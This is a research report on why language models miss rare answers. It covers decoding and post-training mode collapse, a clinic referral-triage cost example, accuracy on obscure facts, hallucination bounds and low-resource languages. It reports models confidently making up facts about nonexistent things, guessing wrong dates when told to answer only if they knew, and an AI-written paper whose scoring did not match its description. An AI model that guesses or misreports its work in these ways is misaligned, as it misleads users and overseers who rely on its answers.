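Decoding can hide a rare answer even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the right probabilities for a letter are 70 per cent for a worn joint and 30 per cent for a tumour, and the model answers with a one-token code for each. Greedy decoding always picks the more probable code, so the output is "worn joint" every time, with no sign of the 30 per cent chance of a tumour. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them, which changes the split to about 84 and 16 per cent.

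Now take 100 such letters, of which 70 really do concern worn joints and 30 tumours:

| Decoding rule | Answers "worn joint" | Answers "tumour" | Correct on all letters | Correct on tumour letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 64% | 16% |
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 30% | 58% | 30% |

Sampling at a higher temperature finds some tumours, but only by luck. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "tumour" for 30 of the 100 letters, and on average 21 of those patients have a worn joint. Prabhakar and colleagues also found that GPT-4 decoded ciphers better at a temperature of 0 than at 1. Raising the temperature is therefore a poor remedy. It would be better to read the 30 per cent probability that the model gives to a tumour and act on that, if the supplier makes the probabilities available.

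Free text complicates this because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, not a whole diagnosis. Suppose the model gives the worn joint a probability of 60 per cent, split equally among three wordings that begin with different tokens, and gives the tumour 40 per cent, all on one wording. Each wording for the worn joint then has only 20 per cent, so greedy decoding picks the first token of the tumour wording. Asking the model for a code from a fixed list avoids this problem.

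### How post-training favours typical answers

Post-training on human judgements passes the raters' preferences on to the model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour replies to which a base model already gives a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A developer can't remove this preference, known as typicality bias, by collecting more ratings of the same kind, because the additional raters will share it.

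A standard formula for the result of such training shows what this does to the probabilities:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(reward/β)

The reward measures how much raters like an answer, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. If raters liked both answers equally, the probabilities would stay at 70 and 30 per cent. Suppose the reward also contains a bonus for familiarity equal to β times the natural logarithm of the answer's original probability. The exponential then equals the original probability, so the training squares each probability and rescales, giving 84 and 16 per cent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would have the same effect. If the clinic then runs this model at a temperature of 0.5, the two effects multiply and the split becomes 97 to 3. The size of the bonus is invented, and real training never reaches the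 formula's result exactly.

Researchers use the term mode collapse for outputs that bunch around one or a few answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes it at least partly to raters' preferences, not just to the training algorithm. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers prepare post-training data, describes ways to counter it, such as keeping good but rare replies when selecting training examples.

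Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how far the bunching goes. They asked models 200 times to choose a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability. An even choice would give each number about 20 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the same number in 94 per cent of calls. The other models varied widely:

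| Model | Calls in which it gave its most frequent number |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% |

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose one option 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time, it chose the first in all 200 calls. The temperature was 1, so decoding didn't cause this. The model's probabilities favoured the first option by about 2.5 million to one. Producing the requested split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

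To test whether post-training was the cause, Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. They measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the requested proportions. This averaged about 20 per cent for the base models, but after post-training it was 34 per cent for Llama, 45 per cent for Mistral and 54 per cent for Qwen. In OLMo 2, the share rose at every stage of post-training, from 24 per cent to 32, 41 and 44. Extra training on computer code, without instructions, did not increase it.

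Raters' preferences can't explain all of this. Mistral's answers also became much more uniform after post-training, even though its developer describes that training as learning from example replies, with no stage based on human ratings. The base models were not reliable either, so post-training seems to strengthen an existing tendency. Jang and colleagues could not separate the effects of the individual training stages, and they had no suitable base versions of the largest models for comparison.

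### Describing the alternatives

A model that always gives the same answer may still be able to describe the alternatives. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities or write a list of 20 choices, its output was within 5 percentage points of the target on every task. The prompt had already stated the target, though, which makes the result less impressive.

A test with real opinion surveys was harder. The researchers described 100 people to GPT-4o by age, sex, education and so on, and had it answer survey questions as each of them. The proportions giving each answer were off by 46 percentage points on average, using the same measure as before. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o what share of the population would give each answer, the error fell to 22 points.

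The clinic could likewise ask the model for a list of possible conditions with a probability for each, instead of a single queue. That might recover a second possibility that post-training has removed from the direct answer. But the study covered opinions and invented proportions, and explicitly left out tasks with a correct answer, such as recalling facts. The clinic would have to test whether the model's stated probabilities for diagnoses are well calibrated.

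A referral letter also differs from a survey question because it has one right queue. A model should send the same letter to the same queue every time, so giving the same answer 200 times out of 200 is not a fault in itself. But you can't tell from the repetition how likely the second possibility was, which is one reason to be careful about treating agreement between repeated answers as a sign of confidence.

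### Some models are too varied

Mode collapse is not inevitable. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 70 to 30 on a question, two people chosen at random will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model's answers are too uniform if they match more often than that, and too varied if they match less often.

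The researchers tested four small post-trained models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma family and two Qwen models. On three large social surveys, both Gemma models and the larger Qwen model were too uniform, with answers that typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those of real respondents. The smaller Qwen model was close to the human level. The researchers also measured how similar pairs of solutions were when the models wrote computer programs. Both Gemma models were again too uniform, but both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers.

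Further training on real human answers corrected the errors in both directions. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models came within 10 per cent of the human level on all three surveys. With fewer examples, the errors could grow. The smaller Qwen model started near the human level but at one point gave matching answers more than twice as often as people did.

This finding weakens any general claim that post-trained models always give the usual answer. It is less reassuring for the clinic, because a model can give rare answers at the right rate but for the wrong cases. A model that labelled a random 1 per cent of the letters as rare conditions would match the clinic's proportions but miss 99 out of 100 rare cases.

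### The most probable answer and the cheapest action

Giving the usual answer can be a good decision. If the model's probabilities are correct, choosing the most probable answer for every letter gives the highest average accuracy that the information in the letters allows. If the clinic told the model to name rare conditions more often, the model would find more of them but make more errors in total.

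However, this rule concentrates the errors on patients with the less likely diagnosis. In the example of 100 letters, each with a 30 per cent chance of a tumour, greedy decoding is right 70 times and misses all 30 tumours, even though no other rule has a higher average accuracy on those letters.

The rule also treats all errors as equally serious. Decision theory instead recommends the action with the lowest expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose the patient described in a letter has a 10 per cent chance of a rare disease. Missing the disease does 20 units of harm, and an unnecessary check by a specialist does 1. For simplicity, assume that a check always finds the disease and does no harm to a patient who has it.

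- Without a check, the expected cost is 0.10 × 20 = 2.
- With a check, the expected cost is 0.90 × 1 = 0.9.

The check is less than half as expensive, although the patient probably doesn't have the disease. The two actions cost the same when 20p = 1 − p, where p is the probability of the disease. That gives p = 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, and above this the check is cheaper. (If every check costs 1, including those that find the disease, the threshold is 5 per cent.)

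| Probability of the rare disease | Expected cost without a check | Expected cost with a check | Most probable answer | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 0.98 | common condition | no check |
| 4.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | common condition | equal |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.90 | common condition | check |
| 60% | 12.00 | 0.40 | rare disease | check |

When the probability of the rare case is between 4.8 and 50 per cent, acting on the most probable answer is the wrong choice. With 1,000 letters at 10 per cent, a clinic that followed the most probable answer would be right about 900 patients and wrong about 100, at a cost of 2,000. If it checked everyone, it would make 900 unnecessary checks, at a cost of 900. Comparing the two policies on accuracy alone would therefore favour the more expensive one.

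The threshold depends entirely on how bad a missed disease is compared with an unnecessary check. If a miss were five times as bad, checking would be worthwhile only when the probability of disease was above 17 per cent. At a threshold of 4.8 per cent, the clinic accepts 20 unnecessary checks for each disease it finds among the borderline letters, and it needs enough specialists to carry them out.

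The swollen knee from the start of the section had an 8 per cent chance of being a tumour, so under these costs the patient should see a specialist. A model that computes this probability correctly but outputs only "worn joint" leaves out the number the decision depends on. Squaring the probabilities, through a temperature of 0.5 or through post-training as in the example above, would reduce the 8 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Worn joint would still be the most probable answer and the model's accuracy would be no lower, but anyone who estimated the chance of a tumour from the model's repeated answers would now decide against seeing the specialist.

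A low threshold gives some protection against a model that underrates the evidence. For the decisive scan, the model put the probability of a tumour at 8 per cent instead of 99, and a threshold of 4.8 per cent would still have sent the patient for a check. But if the model had started from prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against a tumour, its estimate would have been 0.9 per cent, and the patient would have gone to the ordinary queue.

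The clinic might instead describe the consequences of each action to the model and let it choose. Ku and colleagues report that language models choose between gambles almost perfectly when they reason step by step, but that without this reasoning their choices are erratic and sometimes don't depend on the probabilities at all. The chances and payoffs of those gambles were written out, whereas a referral letter does not state the chance of a tumour. Comparing a probability with a threshold takes one line of code, so there is little reason to leave it to the model. Getting an accurate enough probability for the rare condition is harder.

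## How accuracy falls on rarely mentioned facts

The easiest way to measure what a model has lost is to ask it about facts, because a question such as where the poet Dante was born has a short answer that anyone can check. Accuracy falls steeply as facts become rarer, and this was still true of models tested in 2026. Models differ much more in what they do when they lack a fact, with some guessing nearly every time and others nearly always declining to answer.

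### Counting the documents behind each question

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied models whose training text was public. For each question in two large sets, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. They used a program to identify the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

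BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents and over 55 per cent of those that had about 10,000. These counts were rough, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question. A fact counted in 10 documents may therefore have appeared in only three or four.

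The number of documents that mentioned only the subject predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject did not predict whether the model answered correctly. A model can therefore train on a lot of text about a person without learning a particular fact about them.

People who answered the same questions with the source text in front of them did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. For a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection, then trained another without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. The second model did significantly worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly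 on questions that originally had few, so removing those documents could not lower accuracy much.

Mallen and colleagues independently found a similar pattern in the same year. Instead of document counts, they used a subject's popularity on Wikipedia, which is much easier to obtain and which most later tests use.

Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated BLOOM's trend on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on them. That is nearly six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the estimate mainly illustrates how slow the improvement was. Collecting more web text of the same kind also seemed unlikely to help much, because facts that were rare in one of the large collections were usually rare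 in the others.

Looking facts up worked better. When the researchers gave models a paragraph containing the answer, accuracy was slightly higher on rare facts than on common ones. An ordinary keyword search that supplied three Wikipedia paragraphs also improved accuracy at every level of rarity, especially on the rarest facts. However, the search was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare fact, which is one of several retrieval faults that matter for deployment decisions.

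### Seven tiers of obscurity

The most detailed measurements for more recent models come from Li, whose test has 1,400 short questions in seven tiers of 200. Many of the harder ones ask when a museum, bridge or town was founded, or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li sorted the questions using six reference models of increasing strength. Each question went into the tier of the weakest model that answered it correctly, and those that none could answer went into tier seven.

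Li then tested 201 models. For 93 with public weights and known sizes, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points on average for each tenfold increase in parameters. The gain was very uneven across the tiers:

| Tier | Weakest reference model that answered correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14 |
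| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 28 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size not public | 8 |
| 7 | none | 2 |

Increasing a model's size improves accuracy little on the easiest questions, because even small models can answer most of them. It also helps little on the last two tiers, because almost all models with public weights are still too small.

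OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent overall and 67.4 per cent on tier six. The leading models scored only about 22 to 28 per cent on tier seven, and Li attributes some of that to lucky guesses. The overall score is a plain average of the seven tiers, so GPT-5.5 must have averaged about 97 per cent on the first five.

This test also produced Li's finding, described earlier, that models of a given size showed no detectable gain over time. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). If models' storage of facts had improved as fast as their reasoning, the gain would have been about 1.29 points a month.

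Extra reasoning before answering raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average in 30 comparisons of the same model with and without it. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. The benefit was largest on tiers three and four and disappeared on tier seven. Reasoning may help a model retrieve facts stored weakly in its weights, but it can't recover facts that are missing from them.

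These results need independent confirmation. Li is the preprint's only author and works for a company, Pine AI. An AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li's direction. An earlier version subtracted points for wrong answers and reported scores near zero on tier seven for every model. Two outside readers found that the scoring did not match its description. Li then removed the penalty, and the apparent ceiling disappeared.

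The tiers also depend on which questions particular models could answer. Tier seven consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong, so other strong models were likely to do badly on it too. Li dropped about 15 per cent of the candidate questions because a weaker reference model had answered them and a stronger one hadn't, which makes the steps between tiers look cleaner than they are. The tiers still broadly follow obscurity. The computer scientists in tier three had a median of 6,859 citations, compared with 325 in tier seven.

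The test also counts "I don't know" as a failure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On tier five, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 per cent of the questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 per cent. Most of the difference in scores may therefore come from caution rather than lost knowledge, but the test doesn't measure the two separately.

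### A famous subject with an unknown date

Li's questions about institutions and places show how much knowledge can vary from one fact to another about the same kind of subject. Li measured prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the subject, and compared questions about names with questions about founding years:

| Language editions | Average accuracy on names | Average accuracy on founding years |
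|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Models were much better at naming prominent subjects than obscure ones, but their knowledge of founding years did not improve as much with prominence. (The last row covers only 39 questions, so the fall from 53 to 47 per cent may be chance.) Li suggests that thousands of documents may mention a famous bridge while only a few of them give the year it opened. Models knew the founding years of academic journals better than the journals' prominence would predict, but knew those of towns much less well than predicted.

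Li did not count the documents that stated each fact, so this explanation is an inference. But it agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that the number of documents about the subject alone is a poor guide to accuracy. For the clinic, this means a model may describe a rare disease fluently and still fail to identify the department that treats it. Asking the model to describe the disease would not reveal this gap unless the answer mentioned the department.

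Models also gave a wrong year for 37 to 47 per cent of questions about founding years, where any plausible four-digit number can serve as a guess. They gave a wrong name for fewer than 1 per cent of questions about capital cities.

### Knowing less but being right more often

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, found that one model's statements were more reliable when the subject was obscure. They had models list everything they could about a subject, instead of asking separate questions. They measured precision (the share of a model's statements that reference documents supported) and recall (the share of the facts in those documents that the model's list included).

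For the comparison by popularity, they drew 600 subjects from Wikipedia and grouped them by the number of statements about each in Wikidata, a public database of facts:

| Model and measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4, precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
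| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |

GPT-5.4 recalled less about obscure subjects, but a larger share of what it stated was right. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on both measures, and Llama 4 Scout hardly changed. An older test, *Head-to-Tail* (2023), found a similar split. GPT-4 and Llama 2 both answered fewer questions correctly as the subjects became more obscure, but GPT-4 also gave fewer wrong answers, while Llama 2 gave more.

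GPT-5.4's result is compatible with Li's because a model can answer fewer questions and choose them better. Accuracy over all questions is the product of two numbers:

accuracy = coverage × precision

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and precision is the share of those answers that are right. With invented numbers:

| Subjects | Questions | Answered | Right | Accuracy | Precision |
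|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 100 | 90 | 63 | 63% | 70% |
| Obscure | 100 | 30 | 24 | 24% | 80% |

Li's score, which corresponds to the accuracy column, falls by more than half. Precision rises because the model declined to answer most of the questions it would have got wrong.

The prompt also encouraged this by telling the models to return an empty list if they did not know the subject, and to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects but perhaps only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. A model that has to list 100 facts about a famous person will probably include some less reliable ones. In a separate experiment, Giordano and Razniewski varied the number of facts they asked for. GPT-5.4's precision was 66 per cent with the shortest lists and 52 to 55 per cent with most of the longer ones, and DeepSeek's fell further.

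GPT-5.4's precision rose by 7 points, which is modest and not firmly established. With 500 statements checked per group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 3 points. Llama 4 Scout, one of the three models under test, checked the statements for this comparison. Even the obscure subjects had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, so they were probably far better documented than much of Li's tier seven.

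Giordano and Razniewski asked language models about 100 things that do not exist, such as a "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek about 43 and Llama about 91.

Extra reasoning can also make a model less likely to withhold an answer. At the lowest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects, compared with 15 at the highest. Its recall rose from 17 to 31 per cent, while its precision fell from 71 to 54 per cent. Some of the gains from reasoning in Li's test could likewise come from models answering more often, since that test doesn't penalise wrong answers.

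### Long answers about obscure subjects

People often ask chatbots for explanations rather than single facts or lists. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They split each category into three groups by Wikipedia page views, so that each group accounted for a third of the category's views. The most popular group of rivers contained 81 of the nearly 41,000 that have an English article.

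A program split each answer into separate facts, and a small language model checked them against Wikipedia. GPT-5, the strongest of the three, produced the following results in English:

| Subjects | Facts stated per answer | Supported by the subject's own page | Supported when search results were added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, most viewed | 30 | 74% | 66% |
| Rivers, least viewed | 27 | 50% | 53% |
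| Disasters, most viewed | 25 | 88% | 76% |
| Disasters, least viewed | 25 | 63% | 62% |
| Cars, most viewed | 27 | 77% | 67% |
| Cars, least viewed | 27 | 63% | 59% |

GPT-5 made almost as many factual claims about obscure subjects as about famous ones, but fewer of the claims about obscure subjects had support. A reader could not have told from the length of an answer that it was less reliable.

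The size of the drop depends heavily on the evidence used to check the statements. When Braslavski and colleagues used only the subject's own page, support was 14 to 25 points lower for the least viewed subjects than for the most viewed. When they added pages from a Wikipedia search, the gap was only 8 to 14 points. An obscure subject tends to have a short page, so a true statement about it may have no support there. For example, the page on one tropical storm did not confirm that it had never reached hurricane strength, but another page that linked to it did. But the extra pages may also have confused the checker about well-known subjects, whose scores fell when those pages were added.

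River lengths were simpler to check because the researchers could compare them directly with Wikidata. GPT-5's typical error (root mean square) was 51 kilometres for the most viewed rivers and 99 kilometres for the least viewed, even though the least viewed rivers are generally shorter. GPT-5 was also more selective than the two small models. It gave lengths the researchers could check for 420 of the least viewed rivers, while each small model did so for about 500.

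These results do not contradict GPT-5.4's higher precision on obscure subjects, since the models, prompts and subjects all differed. GPT-5.4 was told it could return a short or empty list, while GPT-5's descriptions stayed about the same length regardless of the subject. Asking a model for whatever it knows about an obscure subject would therefore be safer than asking for a full description, though neither study tested this directly.

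### Why a missing fact becomes a guess

In training text, a date usually follows the words "Her birthday is". A base model learns this pattern even if it has never seen the particular person's birthday. It spreads its probability over the possible dates and decoding picks one, so the answer has the right form but is almost certainly wrong.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how often this must happen at a minimum. Their argument relies on a way of estimating how much a sample has missed. Say a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Remove one of the 1,000 statements at random. There is a 20 per cent chance that the remaining text no longer contains that birthday. The next statement drawn from the same source is in nearly the same position as the removed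 one, so it also has about a 20 per cent chance of being new:

share of new statements ≈ statements seen exactly once / all statements

0.20 = 200 / 1,000

Good–Turing estimation, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the share of facts seen exactly once to estimate the probability that the next fact will be new. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model that predicts the source well should give about 20 per cent of its probability to birthdays that were not in that text. But it cannot tell which of those are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all the new birthdays it produces will be false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example, concluding that the model should be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays.

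The 200 birthdays seen once serve only to estimate how many were never seen. Even if the model remembered all 200 correctly, the limit would still apply because of the birthdays missing from the text.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, restate the result in a form that amounts to this:

share of false statements ≥ share of the source missing from the training text − miscalibration − a small correction

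Calibration here concerns the probabilities a model gives to whole statements, not how confident it claims to be. For example, the statements to which a calibrated model gives a probability of one in a million have, on average, that same probability in the source. Training for prediction pushes a base model towards this kind of calibration.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary. Nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.
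- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones, which keeps the correction small.
- Everything in the training text is true. Real text contains errors, which should make a model's error rate higher, not lower.

The original proof also covered only text produced without a question. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know", by comparing writing with a simpler task. Someone shows the model a mixture of true statements and random false ones, half of each, and it has to sort them. It accepts a statement if it gives it a higher probability than 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. For text produced without a question, they prove that:

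error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − miscalibration

A model with no information about a person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one, and misclassifies half of the mixture. Miscalibration in the formula's sense is zero, so the minimum error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent. A random guess is wrong almost exactly as often, 364 times in 365.

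The 20 per cent is a minimum, so a real model may do much worse. According to Kalai and Vempala, their argument gives no statistical reason to expect errors on facts that appear more than once, or on facts that follow a rule, such as sums. But a model can still fail to learn a fact it has seen many times if its weights must also store too much other text, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments. The limit is also little help in predicting errors about a disease that the model could identify by combining general medical knowledge, since the facts about that disease are not arbitrary.

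### How a model can avoid guessing

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements. The limit does not apply to it because it is badly calibrated, always giving an answer that the training text rarely contains. A model that only repeats true statements from its training text also makes no errors, but it predicts the source poorly because it gives no probability to the 20 per cent of birthdays that are new.

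Poor calibration alone does not prevent errors, since a badly calibrated model could still make up birthdays. Das and Srivastava show that, under the same assumptions about facts, errors depend on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training text. If it gives them any, some of that probability will almost certainly fall on false ones. More training text does not solve this as long as the model keeps producing statements that are not in it. To avoid these errors, the model has to abstain or get the fact from another source.

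Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but doing so makes it less well calibrated than the base model. This training does not always work. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers partly blame tests that reward guessing by giving no credit for abstaining.

In Li's results, models differed widely in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Among the questions on the three hardest tiers that a model did not answer correctly, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer 98 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the small versions of GPT-5 and an average of 11 per cent for Claude models.

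The clinic would lose this advantage if the model had to put every letter into one of the ordinary queues. Even a model that had learned to abstain would then have to guess, and the clerk would book the appointment without knowing it was a guess. To prevent this, the clinic would need to add a queue for letters that a person must read.

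## How quality falls in low-resource languages and specialist fields

When a language or profession has produced little text, a model may lack the grammar or rules that all its answers depend on, as well as individual facts such as dates. Researchers have found that quality falls in human languages, programming, medicine and law, but by very different amounts. In one test, GPT-4.1 recognised the purpose of a message almost as well in African languages as in English. In another, GPT-5.4 solved none of the problems it was given in an obscure programming language, then solved all of them once it could run and correct its code.

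### The same questions in many languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, however many people speak it. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, examined FineWeb2, a collection of over 4 billion non-English web documents. Russian made up 13.3 per cent of the documents and French about 7 per cent. African languages together made up less than 0.5 per cent, although Africans speak over 2,000 languages.

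A fair comparison between languages needs the same questions in each. *Global PIQA* (2025) includes 103 everyday questions about objects, time and counting in 131 language varieties. Each has four possible answers, and native speakers checked every translation. Commercial models did well overall, with some averaging more than 90 per cent across languages. But even the best one had a gap of 68 percentage points between its best and worst languages, so it scored at most 32 per cent in the worst, where guessing would give 25. The best model with public weights scored over 25 per cent lower in sub-Saharan African languages than in European or East Asian ones.

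Chance cannot account for most of the gap, although with only 103 questions it can move a low score by about 9 points in either direction, and comparing the highest and lowest scores among 131 languages exaggerates the difference.

The gap also depends on the task. Azime and colleagues give results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in English and 14 African languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Wolof:

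| Task | English | Average of 14 African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise what a message asks for | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| Identify the topic of a text | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Answer questions about a passage | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Answer exam questions on many subjects | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 |
| Solve maths problems | 82.4 | 59.9 |
| Translate | 73.1 | 47.3 |

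The translation score measures overlap with a reference translation, so it is not a percentage of correct answers. A few familiar words are often enough to identify a topic, but whether one sentence follows from another can depend on a small word such as "not". Although sorting referral letters looks like the first two tasks, the right queue for a rare letter may depend on one detail, which makes sorting it more like the fifth.

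Azime and colleagues also compare how well models identify topics in languages from different regions. The best of three models scored 75 per cent for African languages, 83 per cent for languages of the Americas and Oceania, many of them Indigenous, and 88 per cent for languages of western, northern and southern Europe.

A model's English score is a poor guide to its performance in other languages. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 80.6 in English, close to GPT-4.1's 81.0, but only 43.5 in the African languages, where GPT-4.1 averaged 67.0. Its successor Gemma 3, at the same size, scored 79.5 in English and 52.6 in the African languages. The gap between English and the African languages narrowed by 10 points with no gain in English, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model handles these languages.

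Anthropic's own figures also suggest progress. *Multilingual support* lists its models' results on a general exam professionally translated into 14 languages. One Claude model has 96.7 per cent for Hindi, 89.5 for Swahili and 78.9 for Yoruba, while the weakest model listed has 80.1, 64.7 and 46.1. The difference between Hindi and Yoruba is 34 points for the weaker model and 18 for the stronger. Anthropic first included the gap between English and low-resource languages in a system card, the document published with a new model, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6.

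### Words in more pieces

A model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, also puts some languages at a disadvantage. One common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, most merges produce English words, and words in other languages stay split into pieces. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of earlier research, lists this splitting among the reasons models learn low-resource languages poorly.

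Text also costs more to process in a language that needs more tokens. Suppose a letter takes 500 tokens in English and 1,500 in another language. A supplier that charges by the token will charge three times as much to process the second version. A model that accepts 30,000 tokens at once can take 60 of the English letters but only 20 of the others. In training, a billion tokens of the second language contain a third as much content as a billion tokens of English, so that language's share of the training tokens would overstate its share of the content.

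Some languages also need more data because of how they form words. In Zulu, for example, "ngiyakuthanda" means "I love you", and changing who loves whom changes parts of the word. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier findings that such languages need considerably more data to reach similar performance.

Even within one language, a less common script or dialect can lower quality. Badhe and colleagues report that models do worse on messages in Indian languages when people write them in Latin letters, as many do on their phones, even when the model seems to have understood the request. They also describe models that fail reasoning problems in African American English but solve the same problems in standard English. An average score for English or Hindi can hide these differences.

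### Faulty translations and imported customs

Some of the measured gap comes from errors in the tests. Several multilingual tests, including widely used tests of topic classification and reading comprehension, build on FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into about 200 languages. *AfroScope* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Abdulmumin and colleagues that corrects the set for four African languages. A model that translates a sentence properly can lose points if the reference translation is wrong. Mistakes also occur in carefully written tests. In the part of *Global PIQA* that native speakers wrote directly in their own languages, contributors changed 7.3 per cent of the questions in a final check.

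A fault in how a test is run can make a model seem to know less than it does. In the results that Azime and colleagues compiled, Meta's Llama 4 got only 11.2 per cent of the English exam questions right, although guessing among four answers would give 25 per cent. The scoring program probably failed to recognise many of its answers. GPT-4.1's score of 73.9 on English reading is also suspicious, because Gemma 2, a much smaller model with 9 billion parameters, scored 93.7 on the same task.

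Correct translation doesn't make a test suitable for the people who speak the language. A translated question about American school customs still tests knowledge of America. *Global PIQA* therefore also includes 100 questions collected in each of 136 language varieties, about 60 per cent of them on local food, customs and similar subjects.

Badhe and colleagues report that models rank American holidays accurately but do much worse on cultural events in regions with less material online. Models also apply Western norms to local situations and confuse the histories of different Indigenous peoples. An answer may therefore be in flawless Yoruba but describe customs in London. Translating the question into English first might help with the grammar but wouldn't correct the cultural error.

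### Programming languages with little public code

Programming makes it easier to isolate the effect of scarce data. Researchers can set the same problem in many languages, and a computer can run each answer to see if it works. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, gave four models the same tasks in nine languages. They used the number of public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough guide to the amount of training data. On their 227 hardest tasks, OpenAI's o3-mini did as follows:

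| Language | Public projects on GitHub | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1.1% |

Across all models and task sets, the average was 79 per cent for Python and Java, 62 per cent for the next five languages and 9 per cent for Gleam and MoonBit. Most of that 9 per cent came from trivial tasks, such as computing the volume of a cube, where the answer looks the same in many languages.

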